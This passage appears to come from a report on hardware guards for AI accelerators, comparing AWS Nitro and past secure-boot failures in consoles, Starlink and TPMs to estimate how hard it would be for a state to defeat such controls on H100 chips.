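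Customers can rent a whole server without Amazon's usual software on the CPU. The cards still control what that server can reach, so Amazon doesn't need to trust anything the customer runs. This is the main idea of arrangement A. NCC Group, a security firm Amazon hired, reviewed the design in 2023 and found no gaps in Amazon's central claims, but it worked from documents and interviews and didn't try to break into the cards.

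Nitro doesn't need an enclosure because Amazon owns the server, the cards and the building, and its customers have no physical access to them. A state that owned the building could pull out the cards. Nitro is therefore good evidence that an external guard can handle the traffic and keep its rules separate from the main processor, but it doesn't show whether the guard would withstand a hostile owner.

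Amazon's cards also don't guard traffic between the GPUs in a server, which goes over NVLink. Amazon's P5 servers have eight H100s and 3,200 gigabits per second of network bandwidth, or 50 gigabytes per second for each GPU. NVLink is 18 times as fast. Amazon could add a guard to the network without slowing NVLink, the GPUs' main connection, only because NVLink traffic doesn't pass through the guard.

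### What carries over to accelerators

Phones, PCs and bank modules mostly protect their owners from other people, so a better comparison for AI chips is products whose makers have to restrain the buyer. Baker and colleagues list Nvidia and SpaceX among the companies whose secure boot has failed, and both had to restrain their buyers. In 2018 researchers found a flaw in the start-up code of the Nintendo Switch's Nvidia processor that let owners run any software they liked. Exploiting it cost almost nothing, and Nvidia could fix it only in newly made chips. In 2022 Lennert Wouters, a Belgian researcher, got past secure boot on SpaceX's Starlink dish with about $25 of parts.

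Such products have improved. Baker and colleagues note that public methods now break Apple's restrictions only on iPhones that haven't been updated for several years. Microsoft's Xbox One contained an early version of Pluton. Tony Chen, who worked on the console's security, said in a 2019 talk that a physical attack should cost a player more than about ten games, or roughly $600. That would deter a player, but not a state trying to unlock 10,000 H100s worth about $300 million. If breaking each chip took three hours, as it did with AMD's TPM, the work would take 30,000 hours, or a year for 15 people.

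The older connection between a PC and its TPM carries at most about 17 megabytes per second. NVLink on an H100 is more than 50,000 times as fast, so tapping it would take far better equipment than a $10 board. But in arrangement B the guard sends the accelerator only keys and approvals, which are as small as a TPM's messages and would be as easy to record if the designer left them unencrypted.

The table sets these cases against the parts of the failure model.

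| Part that can fail | Cases that bear on it | Why an accelerator might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Root of trust, in B and C | AMD's built-in TPM, EntrySign, the Switch, Starlink | The owner may be a state with many identical chips to practise on |
| Built-in policy engine, in C | Confidential computing flaws, the IBM 4758's commands | Rules about AI training are harder to define and change more often |
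| External guard, in A and B | STMicroelectronics and Infineon chips, the HSM that Ledger's researchers broke | A new guard could have an open design and fewer functions |
| Connection to the guard, in B | Separate TPMs | The designer can encrypt the messages from the start |
| Enclosure, in A | IBM's Level 4 cards | It must be larger, release far more heat and resist an owner with unlimited time |

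None of these cases gives the probability of a successful attack. Researchers publish the attacks that work, but nobody knows how many attempts failed, and a count of flaws doesn't show how many chips an owner could have unlocked. Bug bounties could give a rough idea of what an attack costs. If a company offers a large reward for breaking a guard and nobody claims it for years, the attack probably costs more than the reward. Baker and colleagues found that even companies with bug bounties rarely offer more than $100,000 for the most serious hardware flaws, which is about the price of three or four H100s.
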